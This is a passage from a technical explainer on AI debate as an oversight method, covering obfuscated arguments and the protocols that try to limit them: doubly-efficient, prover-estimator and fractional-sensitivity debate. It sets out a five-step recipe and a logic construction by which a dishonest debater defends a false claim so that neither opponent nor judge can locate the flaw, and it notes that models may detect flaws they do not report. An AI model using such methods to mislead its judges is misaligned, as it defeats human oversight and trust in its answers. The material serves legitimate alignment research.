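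The same research compared how well a model can tell good answers from bad ones with how well it can say what is wrong with the bad ones. If a model is much better at the first, it can detect flaws that it doesn't report. Leike says that the gap between the two abilities was surprisingly small, and that his team struggled to find a clear case of it even in programming tasks designed to show it. This suggests that arguments like the one about RSA-2048, where the flaw is easy to detect and hard to name, were uncommon in the answers they tested. But nobody had built those answers to hide their flaws. Leike was also worried that the gap didn't shrink as the models got larger. The models were from 2022, so the results are a poor guide to how large the gap is now.

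More recent training methods also check the criticism. Li and colleagues describe 2025 work by Shao and colleagues on mathematical reasoning, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises that criticism. This discourages the first model from raising objections that are convincing but wrong, as long as the second can recognise them. Developers have used this method in large-scale training, which is better evidence than any informal game that criticism can be useful when it is itself checked. The method suits mathematics especially well because a disputed step either follows from the previous ones or doesn't, and a checker who doubts an objection can work through that step again.

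## False arguments in which neither side can find the flaw

A checker can test an objection only after somebody has said which step is wrong. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can locate the flaw. Giving the honest debater more time to speak wouldn't help, because that debater has no refutation to present, unlike an honest debater facing the stalling tactics that Kovařík and Carey describe.

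In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that people could build false arguments about ordinary physics, in plain English, in which neither side could find the flaw. Geoffrey Irving and others had raised this possibility in theory some years earlier.

### Debates about icebergs and water pipes

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Barnes and colleagues picked puzzles that their debaters understood well and that attentive judges often got wrong. The team avoided one about slinkies because they could see what happens in videos but nobody could easily explain why. In each debate, one person honestly defended the correct answer and another defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly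 more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Early debates without a fixed structure missed this target even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

Judges hired online did poorly, partly because they weren't paying attention. The researchers therefore accepted only people who got all five questions right on a short critical reasoning test and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could follow an argument but couldn't solve the puzzles themselves.

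The 2020 rule changes dealt with evasive answers and shifting definitions, but not with a problem that had already appeared in a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes. Beth Barnes, who played both debaters, believed that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both pipes, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe and that its water would go further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

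The debater could have told the judge about the perpetual motion machine. But the judge would then have had to weigh one whole argument against another, and debate is meant to let the judge decide a single small claim instead.

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought they could build a false argument of this kind for every physics question they were studying. They published claim trees for an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early splits, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and checking every claim seemed to be the easiest way to find it.

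The evidence that this strategy works is limited. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that her team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" it. They had written some of these arguments and judged from reading them that a debater could get good at the strategy with practice, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other physicists could find the flaws. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work, and take it as a sign that training would probably lead to obfuscation in some settings. That seems a little strong, because the people who wrote the arguments were deliberately looking for weaknesses in the debate rules. But a model rewarded for winning debates would also have an incentive to exploit such weaknesses.

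### A recipe that works better if nobody knows the answer

Barnes and Christiano describe roughly how to defend an answer that may be false:

1. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that the subclaim is substantial enough to help prove the answer if it is false but everyone assumes it is true.
3. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
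4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
5. Support each of those two claims in the same way, and keep going.

The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the mistake in her argument is. Not knowing helps her, because an opponent with the same knowledge probably won't know either. To build the argument, she only has to find things that neither side knows, while her opponent has to find out the truth about them.

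Barnes and Christiano show how this works in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She chooses an unrelated statement, A, that is 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

- A
- A ⇒ F (if A is true, then F is true)

In logic, an "if … then" claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, A ⇒ F is false if A is true, and true if A is false. Exactly one of Alice's two claims is therefore false, but Bob can't tell which without knowing whether A is true.

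Alice then splits both claims again, using two more statements, B and C, each 50% likely to be true. She supports A with B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. She supports A ⇒ F with C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). There are four equally likely cases.

| Case | B ⇒ A | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false, B true | **false** | true | true | true |
| A false, B false | true | **false** | true | true |
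| A true, C true | true | true | **false** | true |
| A true, C false | true | true | true | **false** |

The same step works at every level. To support any claim P, Alice picks a new statement Q and claims Q ⇒ P and (Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P. If P is true, both subclaims are true, because an "if … then" claim is true whenever its second part is true. If P is false, exactly one subclaim is false, because the second is false when the first is true and true when the first is false. So if Alice's original claim is false, exactly one leaf is false, however many times she splits the argument.

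After ten levels, the argument has 1,024 leaves. If the judge checks ten of them at random, she finds the false one about 1% of the time, and she would need to check 512 for an even chance. If Bob guesses a branch at each split, he reaches the false leaf in one of 1,024 debates on average. Alice needs to think of only ten statements, because the debate follows a single path.

No honest debater talks in the way shown in the last column of the table, so a judge might well be suspicious of this argument. The example shows that the numbers can be this bad, but whether the same thing can happen in arguments that sound normal depends on the physics trees.

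The false answer can also rest on several errors. Barnes and colleagues imagine debaters who know the correct count over a long range and can count short ranges exactly, but can only estimate the ranges in between. If they are counting primes, Alice could overstate the total by eight. She estimates the count for each half of the range and adjusts both estimates equally so that they add up to her total. Bob's estimates are no better than hers, so he has to guess which half to dispute, and each guess excludes about half of the remaining extra primes. If the range is halved ten times and the eight extra primes end up in eight different short ranges, he reaches one of them in about one of every 128 debates.

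### A number with factors that nobody can find

RSA-2048 is a more natural example. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody can find its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. She chooses X so that a factor seems equally likely to be on either side.

Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so for RSA-2048 Alice only has to consider numbers up to about 10^308. She keeps splitting this range in half until each leaf is the claim that a single number isn't a factor, which the judge can check by dividing. Reaching a leaf takes about 1,024 splits. Exactly one leaf is false, and if Bob guesses at every split, his chance of reaching it is about 1 in 10^308. If he could reliably tell which half was wrong, he would find the factor after about 1,024 choices. RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can find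 such factors in a reasonable time.

Bob can prove that the test is reliable, but Alice can reply that his proof contains a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't believe this would defeat debate, because Bob might convince the judge that such a mistake would be far easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. Alice's failure to find a mistake would then count heavily against her, while Bob's failure to find a factor would mean very little. A commenter asked why the judge couldn't check every step of Bob's proof. She probably could, since Barnes told Filan the proof isn't very long. The researchers could also ban arguments that obviously depend on finding factors.

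These replies rely on mathematicians having studied both problems for decades and knowing which one is hard. A judge of a physics debate has no such knowledge to rely on. Barnes and Christiano point out that even in mathematics, people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

### What the judge sees

| | Honest argument for a true answer | Obfuscated argument for a false answer |
|---|---|---|
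| The argument | Long, and a few wrong steps would ruin it | Long, and a few wrong steps would ruin it |
| The debater who made it | "An error is unlikely enough that you should trust this" | "An error is unlikely enough that you should trust this" |
| The opponent | "There is an error somewhere, but I can't find it" | "There is an error somewhere, but I can't find it" |
| A step that the judge checks | Correct every time | Correct almost every time |

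The opponent's statement in the middle column is a lie, and the same statement in the right-hand column is true. Anyone can say that an argument contains an error somewhere, because saying so doesn't commit them to anything the judge could check.

A judge learns little by checking a few leaves of a long argument. Suppose every argument has 1,024 leaves, half of the arguments are honest, and the other half are obfuscated, with one false leaf each. If she checks ten leaves of an argument and all are correct, the probability that it is obfuscated falls from 50% to 49.8%. To bring it down to 10%, she would have to check about 910 leaves.

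A fixed rule for handling unlocated errors doesn't solve the problem either. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues used, an argument stands if the opponent can't show a flaw, so obfuscated arguments win and debate loses soundness. If unlocated errors counted against an argument, a dishonest debater could defeat any long and delicate true argument by claiming it contained an error, and debate would lose completeness.

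The honest physics arguments were long and delicate. Two that Barnes and Christiano published had around 30 claims each, with less than half of the tree expanded. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between one debater who was almost 100% sure and another who said 96%. Small differences like this matter in a long argument. An argument that needs 30 independent steps has about a 97% chance of being right if each step is 99.9% certain, but only a 29% chance if each is 96% certain. To decide in favour of the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

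The judge could decide more accurately if she knew whether the opponent would have found an error had there been one. The honest debater would have to convince her that the opponent would have, but may be unable to. The claim may be false, since an honest argument can also be too complicated for anyone to check. It may be true without the honest debater knowing it. Or the honest debater may know it only from having seen many similar problems, which makes it hard to prove to a judge who hasn't seen them.

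### What limited debaters can establish

The theorems about PSPACE and NEXP assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters' computing time grows only polynomially with the length of the question, people can trust only answers to questions in a much smaller class called MA.

MA is short for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited ability, writes a proof of polynomial length. Arthur has polynomial time to check it and can toss coins to decide what to look at. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if Arthur has a checking method with two properties:

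- If the answer is "yes", Merlin has a proof that Arthur accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- If the answer is "no", Arthur accepts each possible proof with probability at most 1/3.

Arthur can make errors as rare as he likes by repeating the check and taking the majority answer. If he flipped no coins and made no errors, this would be the definition of NP. MA contains NP and is contained in PSPACE, and many complexity theorists suspect that MA and NP are equal.

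In debate, the opponent is in Arthur's position. With limited computing power, it can read all of a short argument or check random parts of a longer one. Random checks work only if the argument would have many flaws if its conclusion were false. If neither method would find a flaw, the opponent's silence isn't evidence that the argument is correct.

Debate can still save the judge a lot of work when an argument is short enough for the opponent to read in full, because the opponent can read it for her. But Barnes and Christiano had hoped debate would also work for arguments too large for anyone to read.

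They worry that being limited to MA matters in practice, because experts are often right to be 90% confident in something they couldn't prove to a layperson in small steps. An expert uses concepts that make the reasoning much shorter, and may trust those concepts because of experience rather than any argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the same gap for an AI that has learned efficient shortcuts. For example, if the AI needs a million steps and the version a person could check needs the square of that, somebody would have to write out a trillion steps.

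Barnes gave Filan an example where even an honest argument has this form. Suppose a model relies on a rule of thumb because it worked well throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model could claim that the rule worked on the first half of the training data and on the second half, and let its opponent dispute either claim. But an efficient model doesn't keep a record of how well each rule did on each example. The opponent therefore can't tell which half to dispute, and the first debater can't confirm that both claims are true.

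### Why task decomposition has the same problem

Checking every leaf of a tree would always expose the error, but for RSA-2048 that could take about 10^308 divisions. Amplification avoids this work by relying on what the model has already learned. Barnes explained in a comment on the 2020 article that this reliance exposes amplification to an equivalent problem, in which the person splits a question into subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer.

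Suppose the person wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime. If she asks the model to run a primality test, she gets the right answer. If she instead asks whether it has a factor below X and whether it has one above X, the model can't work out either answer. It may have learned to say "no", because that is correct for most ranges of numbers of this size. If it does, she combines the two answers and wrongly concludes that RSA-2048 is prime, and the developers train the next model to say so.

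The person in this example has chosen an unlucky split, and nobody is trying to deceive anyone. She may not notice that the split is bad, because a good one would also have given her plausible answers that fit together. Barnes argues that people can't always tell the two trees apart without unpacking them completely, which amplification was supposed to make unnecessary.

It would help if the model said when it didn't know, but even accurate statements of doubt can mislead the person who combines them. In the logic example with 1,024 leaves, each leaf has a 99.9% chance of being true. There is always one false leaf, so the whole argument is always wrong, but somebody who treated the leaves as independent would give it a 37% chance of being right.

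### Debating whether an argument is suspicious

The obvious response is to let the honest debater say that the other side's argument looks obfuscated, and to debate that claim. When a commenter suggested this, Barnes agreed that it was the natural next step but doubted that the honest debater could justify the accusation. After solving enough physics problems, a person may feel that one approach will get messy and another will be clean, without being able to say why. Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics might look suspicious to her if it avoided the simpler method of following the energy. In quantum physics, neither she nor a judge would know what a reasonable argument looks like.

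Barnes and Christiano looked for features that distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. One candidate was that the argument isn't how the debater reached the conclusion, but honest debaters also leave out their real reasons when these are shortcuts that the judge wouldn't accept. Length and reliance on many separate steps don't distinguish the two kinds either.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a test that doesn't rely on anyone's intuition about the subject. In the RSA case, Bob multiplies two large primes he has chosen and gives the product to a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. He asks whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy says there is none, Bob can reveal the factor and show that Alice claims to know things she doesn't.

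This works only if Bob can make similar problems whose answers he knows, and sometimes he can't. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length that can't feasibly be reversed. If the dispute is about which text produces a given string, Bob can start with a text, compute its string and use that as his test. But if it is about finding an ending for a given text that makes its string all zeros, he can't prepare a solved example, because finding even one solution is too hard.

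A commenter asked what would stop the fresh copy of Alice from saying "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against Alice if Bob's problems were about as hard as the one in the debate, but that nobody knew a useful way to define that similarity. The test is a good idea for factoring but currently has no general version.

### Writing out the whole argument

Another commenter suggested that each debater write out a complete argument in language the judge understands before the debate begins. The opponent could then quote any passage that was unsupported or contradicted another. Barnes agreed that this would work and said it was close to how she imagined running debate in practice. But it only works for arguments short enough to write down, so it doesn't go beyond MA.

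The doubly-efficient protocols of 2024 avoid obfuscated arguments in this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a large code change to illustrate the extra work this requires. The debater who wrote the code would have to explain how and why every piece of it works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. In an ordinary debate, it would have to explain only the piece that the reviewer disputed.

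Writing out the whole argument also weakens the case for debate. Barnes and Christiano point out that if developers have enough computing power to check every step, they could train a model to imitate a human judge and run it over the whole argument. An opponent would still be useful if that model missed errors that a person would recognise once somebody pointed them out.

### Finding out which arguments debaters can check

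If debaters can't find the flaws in every large argument, developers might still learn which kinds they can check reliably, and trust only those. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* thought this promising because an obfuscated argument has to spread a small chance of error over a great many leaves, which is a demanding condition. It is easy to meet when the leaves are ranges that might contain a factor, but it may be hard in subjects where a lie would soon contradict something else. The commenter suggested trying to build an obfuscated argument against the reliability of the test for primes and, if this proved difficult, working out why.

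The reply distinguished RSA-2048 from a weaker kind of obfuscation that is probably common. For example, if somebody asks for the best plan, Alice may offer the best one she has found while knowing that more work would turn up a better one. Bob can win by doing that work. Developers could give each side extra computing power in turn and see whether the result changes. With RSA-2048, no realistic increase would change the result, because there is an enormous gap between knowing nothing about the factors and finding one.

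An experimenter who knew more physics than both debaters could also test for this problem directly, by building arguments around facts that neither debater knew and measuring how often they found the false step. The results would be better evidence of how common the problem is than the trees from 2020, which only their makers had examined closely. They would not show whether more capable debaters could hide errors that no experimenter knew how to create.

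Barnes and Christiano considered giving up on using debate to prove knowledge that comes from experience. Barnes told Filan about one alternative, imitative generalisation, in which a model's rules of thumb have to be in a form that people can assess. Suppose every husky in a set of training photographs is standing in snow. A model trained in the usual way may learn that snow means "husky". If people instead receive written instructions for labelling the dogs, they can see that snow is a poor way to identify a breed, even though an instruction to use it fits all of the photographs. Barnes didn't think anyone had a workable version. The instructions would have to be as easy to optimise as a neural network and still be understandable to people.

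Barnes and Christiano would still trust one other kind of argument, which stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. Suppose an argument with 1,024 leaves can reach a false conclusion only if at least a quarter of its leaves are false. If its conclusion is false, ten random checks would find a false leaf at least 94% of the time, compared with 1% in the logic example. Li and colleagues call obfuscated arguments a major obstacle for the earlier protocols, and the newer ones make progress by requiring this robustness.

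## Protocols that limit hidden errors, and the arguments they exclude

If neither debater can find the one false step in a long argument, the rules of the debate have to compensate. They can require Alice to write out every step, so that Bob only has to read them, or allow only arguments whose conclusions would still hold if a few steps were false.

### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen developed with Irving and Georgios Piliouras, takes the first approach. Alice writes out the complete record of her reasoning, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater does little more work than solving the problem requires, and the number of questions for the judge doesn't grow with the length of the record. Both are true even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

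One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice follows a written plan that excludes any study with a clear methodological flaw. For each study, she estimates how likely a person is to see such a flaw. If she says 75% and Bob objects, human raters look at that one study, and Alice wins if close to three quarters of them see a flaw.

This version also deals with the improbable dice rolls that Bob couldn't dispute under the 2018 protocol. Alice has to state the probability of each outcome, and a random number decides which one occurs. Each debater gets half of that number from a separate copy of the other debater, so neither can control it.

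Errors of one part in a million in the probabilities could still add up over a million steps and change the final answer. The researchers therefore assume that if every probability shifts by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times that amount. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K², so with a million steps, the method saves work only if K is well below 1,000. The constants in the proof are also so large that even K = 1 would take millions of answers. Later protocols rely much more heavily on a similar robustness assumption.

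Doubly-efficient debate covers only problems where Alice can write out a polynomial-length argument in which a person could check every step. That excludes conclusions that a model reached through shortcuts it can't spell out. The protocol also requires a lot of computation for claim trees. Li and colleagues point out that the judge answers a single question, but the debaters must still work through all q^d leaves. With 99 subclaims per claim (q) and six levels (d), that is almost a trillion leaves.

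In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same method to the judge's own reasoning. After the debate, Alice writes out the reasoning the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a faulty step in it. For any problem that debate can settle with a polynomial-time judge, the number of bits the judge has to read then grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. This is close to the minimum, because a judge has to read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the question. Choosing at random which bits to read lowers that minimum by at most about three.

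However, the debaters in this theorem have unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether anything similar holds for debaters with limited computing power. Also, the amount the judge reads is not what makes obfuscated arguments a problem.

### Bob gives odds instead of naming the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, lets the debaters follow a single path down the tree again. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true and no longer has to say which one is false. Alice, the prover, has to show that his estimates are wrong.

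1. Alice answers the question, and Bob says how likely her answer is to be right. A random draw at Bob's odds decides whether Alice gets a small first reward. If Bob gives her answer 70%, she gets the reward 70% of the time.
2. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims. She also bets that Bob's probability for the claim is too high or too low, or declines to bet.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw at these odds picks one combination, which makes the claim true or false and settles Alice's bet. If Bob had given the claim 70% and the draw makes it true, "too low" wins 30% of the stake and "too high" loses 30%.
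4. Alice chooses one subclaim. The debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and the probability that Bob gave it.
5. At a leaf, the human judge's answer settles the last bet.

Bob loses whatever Alice wins. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ at each level, where ρ is a limit on how fragile Alice's arguments may be. If ρ is 4 and the tree has three levels, the first reward is 1/256, and successive bets have stakes of 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

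Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to reviewing code. Finding a bug by reading is hard, but a reviewer can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If Alice's program has a bug that neither she nor Bob can locate, Bob assigns low probabilities to her claims about the program, and she can't say which of those probabilities is unreasonable.

### Why a lie earns almost nothing

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten subclaims is false, and neither debater has any idea which. For simplicity, suppose also that the judge can look up whether a given range contains a factor.

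Bob knows from the quick test that the number isn't prime, so he gives Alice's answer a 0% probability of being correct, and she gets no first reward. He then says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent with the 0%, so Alice can't win anything by betting that his estimates are inconsistent.

That leaves the last bet. Bob's probabilities imply that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. Alice chooses a range and bets that 90% is too low. She wins 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the range has no factor, and loses 0.9 in the tenth. On average, she gets

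0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

If she bets that 90% is too high, the signs reverse and the average is still zero. She can profit only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is. Her lie therefore earns nothing on average, even though nobody has found the flaw.

For less tidy arguments, Bob needs probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, meaning that none of her bets makes money on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can produce such probabilities with only somewhat more computing power than Alice. The proof starts with a Bob who considers every combination equally likely. If some bet would let Alice profit, Bob's probabilities are shifted to remove the profit, and this repeats until no such bet is left. The number of shifts is limited, which limits the computing power the final Bob needs.

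Nobody could carry out this procedure, because checking whether a bet makes money requires knowing the correct answers. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but developers would have to hope that training finds one. The computation he needs also includes a factor of 2^(3q), because he needs a probability for every combination of subclaims. This factor is 64 with two subclaims per split, about a billion with ten, and about 10^89 with 99, so the protocol is practical only when each claim is split into a few subclaims.

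The guarantee has two further limits. First, it is an average over many questions, so it removes the incentive to lie but doesn't show the judge who is right in a particular debate. Second, Bob's strategy depends on Alice's. In training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he can adapt to her current strategy. He also has to be able to use whatever Alice knows. If Alice were a much stronger model, she might find profitable bets that Bob couldn't anticipate.

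### Why an honest prover needs a stable argument

Bob may also be the dishonest one. If he gives a true claim a low probability, Alice picks the subclaim on which he is furthest from the truth and bets against him. He can keep lying until the human judge's answer exposes him, or return to the truth along the way, which makes his new probabilities contradict his old ones. Because the stakes grow, Alice then wins more than all her earlier losses.

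This works only if a large lie about the claim requires a fairly large lie about at least one subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. This bound must hold whether the errors are independent or all occur together. If ρ is 4 and each subclaim has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance.

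In a tree with a single level and ρ = 4, the first reward is 1/16 and the stakes are 1/4 and 1. If Alice and Bob are both honest, Alice receives only the first reward.

Suppose Alice's claim depends on 99 subclaims, all true. Bob gives the claim 0%, so she doesn't get the first reward. He then says that exactly one of the subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent with his 0%, so Alice wins nothing on the first bet. Her last bet is that his 98/99 for one of the subclaims is too low. The judge agrees, and she wins 1/99, or about 0.010. Bob therefore loses less by lying about the whole claim than he would have by being honest.

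If the claim needs only a majority of the 99 subclaims and 66 of them are true, Bob can't hide his lie this way. To make his 0% consistent, he has to say that at least 17 of the 66 are false, which leaves 49, one short of a majority. If he spreads his doubt evenly, he is wrong by 17/66, or 26%, on each of them. Alice then wins about 0.26, four times as much as she would get from an honest Bob. Even if he moves partway back to the truth after his first lie, he still loses more than he would by being honest.

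Setting ρ to 99 would protect the honest Alice in the first case, but it would also shrink the first reward, her gain from honesty when Bob plays well. With three levels, this reward is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and about 1/96,000,000 if ρ is 99. Detecting a difference that small during training would take an enormous number of debates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the protocol needs stability "only for usefulness, not safety". Without stability, false claims still can't win, but some true claims can't win either. Alice also has to know the correct answer to every subclaim she uses, which rules out other true arguments.

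The 2025 preprint contained an error in its main theorem. The preprint defined stability in terms of the probability of each subclaim given the others, while the corrected version of July 2026 uses the overall probability of each subclaim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake and became coauthors.

### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think people should change their minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She said the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano had published. In her view, the problem had always been completeness, since a judge who ignores every argument that might be obfuscated also ignores honest ones.

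The proof that the test for primes works is one of these honest arguments. It needs every step to be correct, so it is as unstable as a list of ranges without factors. But mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly tell whether a step is right. Barnes would like a protocol that lets people trust long and delicate arguments when the debaters have a fast way to find any flaw. She also found the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading.

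When the authors announced the protocol, they credited Barnes with having already discussed the need for stability, and said they hadn't settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch based on debate, replied to Barnes that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should still change their views significantly, because they wouldn't have known that the problem only affects completeness.

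Rejecting some true claims is safer than accepting false ones, and no earlier protocol had managed this against limited debaters without making them write everything out. But people want debate for questions they can't answer themselves, and a judge who rejects most honest arguments on such questions isn't much use.

How many she would turn down is an empirical question. The authors originally hoped to get stable arguments from many independent pieces of evidence, but a judge may not be able to tell whether the pieces are independent. Pfau suggested testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where only the debaters can see the textbook. A dishonest debater could present a different valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook author would find natural. Pfau admitted that it's unclear what independent evidence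 for that would look like.

### Object to the argument, or pick a subclaim at random

Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption in her research is justified. Everyone agrees to accept her claim if a majority of the 99 relevant papers are correct and support the assumption. Each subclaim is that one particular paper is correct and supports it.

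1. Alice says which of the subclaims are true. Her answers have to imply her main claim, or she loses immediately.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result exceeds a limit set in advance, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim.
4. At a leaf, the human judge decides. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer, and Bob wins if not.

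Suppose Alice says 66 of the papers support the assumption. If the majority is against it, at least 17 of those 66 answers must be wrong, so Bob has at least a 26% chance of finding a wrong one by picking at random. But if she says 50 papers support it, a single wrong answer is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. He objects that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses even if her count is right.

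Exaggerating doesn't help her for long. If 50 papers support the assumption and she says that 66 do, 16 of her answers are wrong, and Bob picks one of these 24% of the time.

### Sensitivity as a linear program

The number Bob calculates is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. The corrected version of prover-estimator debate includes a proof that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ, so the two protocols have the same requirement.

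To define it, take the truth values that Alice has given to her subclaims. A set of subclaims is sensitive if reversing exactly those values would reverse the conclusion. Bob doesn't know which answers are wrong, but if the conclusion is wrong, the wrong answers form a sensitive set. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that one can give to the sensitive sets without overloading any subclaim:

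ρ = max Σ w_B, with every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim i, Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the sets B that contain i

Here w_B is the weight of the sensitive set B, and the first sum covers all sensitive sets. If there are many small sensitive sets that don't overlap, each can have a weight of 1, and ρ is large. An error can then be hidden in any one of many sets.

This is a linear program, meaning that it maximises a sum under limits that are also sums. Every such problem has a counterpart, called the dual, with the same optimal value:

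ρ = min Σ t_i, with every t_i ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive set B, Σ t_i ≥ 1 over the subclaims i in B

Bob uses this second form to decide which subclaim to check. He gives each subclaim i a weight t_i so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1, while keeping the total weight ρ as small as possible. He then picks subclaim i with probability t_i/ρ. Since the wrong answers form a sensitive set, their weights add up to at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

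If Alice claims a two-thirds majority, with 66 of 99 papers supporting her, every sensitive set contains at least 17 of those 66. Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. He can't use a smaller total, because spreading weight equally over all sets of 17 of those papers gives the same total in the first form. With more papers, the total approaches (2/3)/(1/6) = 4, because Alice counts on two thirds of all papers and about a sixth of all papers would have to be wrong to overturn her majority.

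If 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, each of those 50 is a sensitive set by itself. These sets don't overlap, so each can have a weight of 1, for a total of 50. In the dual, Bob has to give each of these papers a weight of 1, which also adds up to 50, so ρ = 50.

Suppose the conclusion is a conjunction of q subclaims and Alice says all of them are true. Reversing any one of them reverses the conclusion, so there are q sensitive sets with one subclaim each. Giving each of these sets a weight of 1 shows that ρ is at least q. In the dual, giving every subclaim a weight of 1 covers every sensitive set, because each set contains at least one subclaim, so ρ is at most q. Therefore ρ = q.

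### What sensitivity costs over several levels

If Alice's main claim is false, Bob has to pick a false subclaim at every level to catch her. He has at least a 1/ρ chance of doing so each time, so on average he catches her in at least one of every ρ^d debates. Each debate uses one human judgement, and developers can repeat the debate until they are confident. The table below assumes 99 subclaims per claim, three levels, and the same kind of argument at every split.

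| Alice's argument at each split | ρ | ρ³ | Debates needed to catch a lie with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds majority | 4 | 64 | 191 |
| 50 of 99 | 50 | 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

The tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. For two-thirds majorities, the judge needs a tiny fraction of that many judgements. For conjunctions, random debates would take three times as many judgements as checking every leaf once and could still miss the error.

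This guarantee holds for each individual question, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate. Bob can use the same strategy against every Alice, so he doesn't have to keep adapting to her during training. He never needs a probability for every combination of 99 subclaims. For a majority, the symmetry between papers makes the linear program easy to solve. In general, though, the number of sensitive sets can grow exponentially with q, so Alice would have to use rules that Bob can analyse.

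### No protocol can do much better without more information

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of human judgements needed. They treat the judge and an honest Bob as one checker that sees the entire tree, can question Alice freely, and can ask for human judgements on any leaves, choosing each leaf after seeing the answers so far. If every split has sensitivity at least ρ, a checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε for any possible human judgements must ask for at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d judgements.

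For 95% reliability with 99 subclaims and three levels, this comes to 58 judgements if ρ is 4, and about 873,000 if the argument is a conjunction. The number of judgements the protocol needs also grows with ρ^d, so no other protocol can improve on it by more than a modest factor.

A checker that asks few questions can't cover all the places where an error might be. If it asks m questions, there is always some set of leaves where different human judgements would reverse the main claim, and the checker looks at any leaf in that set with probability at most m/ρ^d. Alice can put her errors there, and the checker will usually miss them.

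The count includes Bob's questions. If he predicts what a person would say about a leaf, that counts as one question even though no person was involved. The bound therefore applies to the total work of checking. As in doubly-efficient debate, Bob could leave only one question for the judge, but he would then have to do the rest of the checking himself.

The bound also treats human judgement as a black box, so the only way to learn what a person would say about a leaf is to ask about that leaf. The leaves must also be different questions, since otherwise one answer could settle several of them. Some famous results about checking long computations avoid such limits by using the computation's code. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement, since this would require reading the code that implements it. They leave open whether a weaker assumption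 than a black box would allow better protocols.

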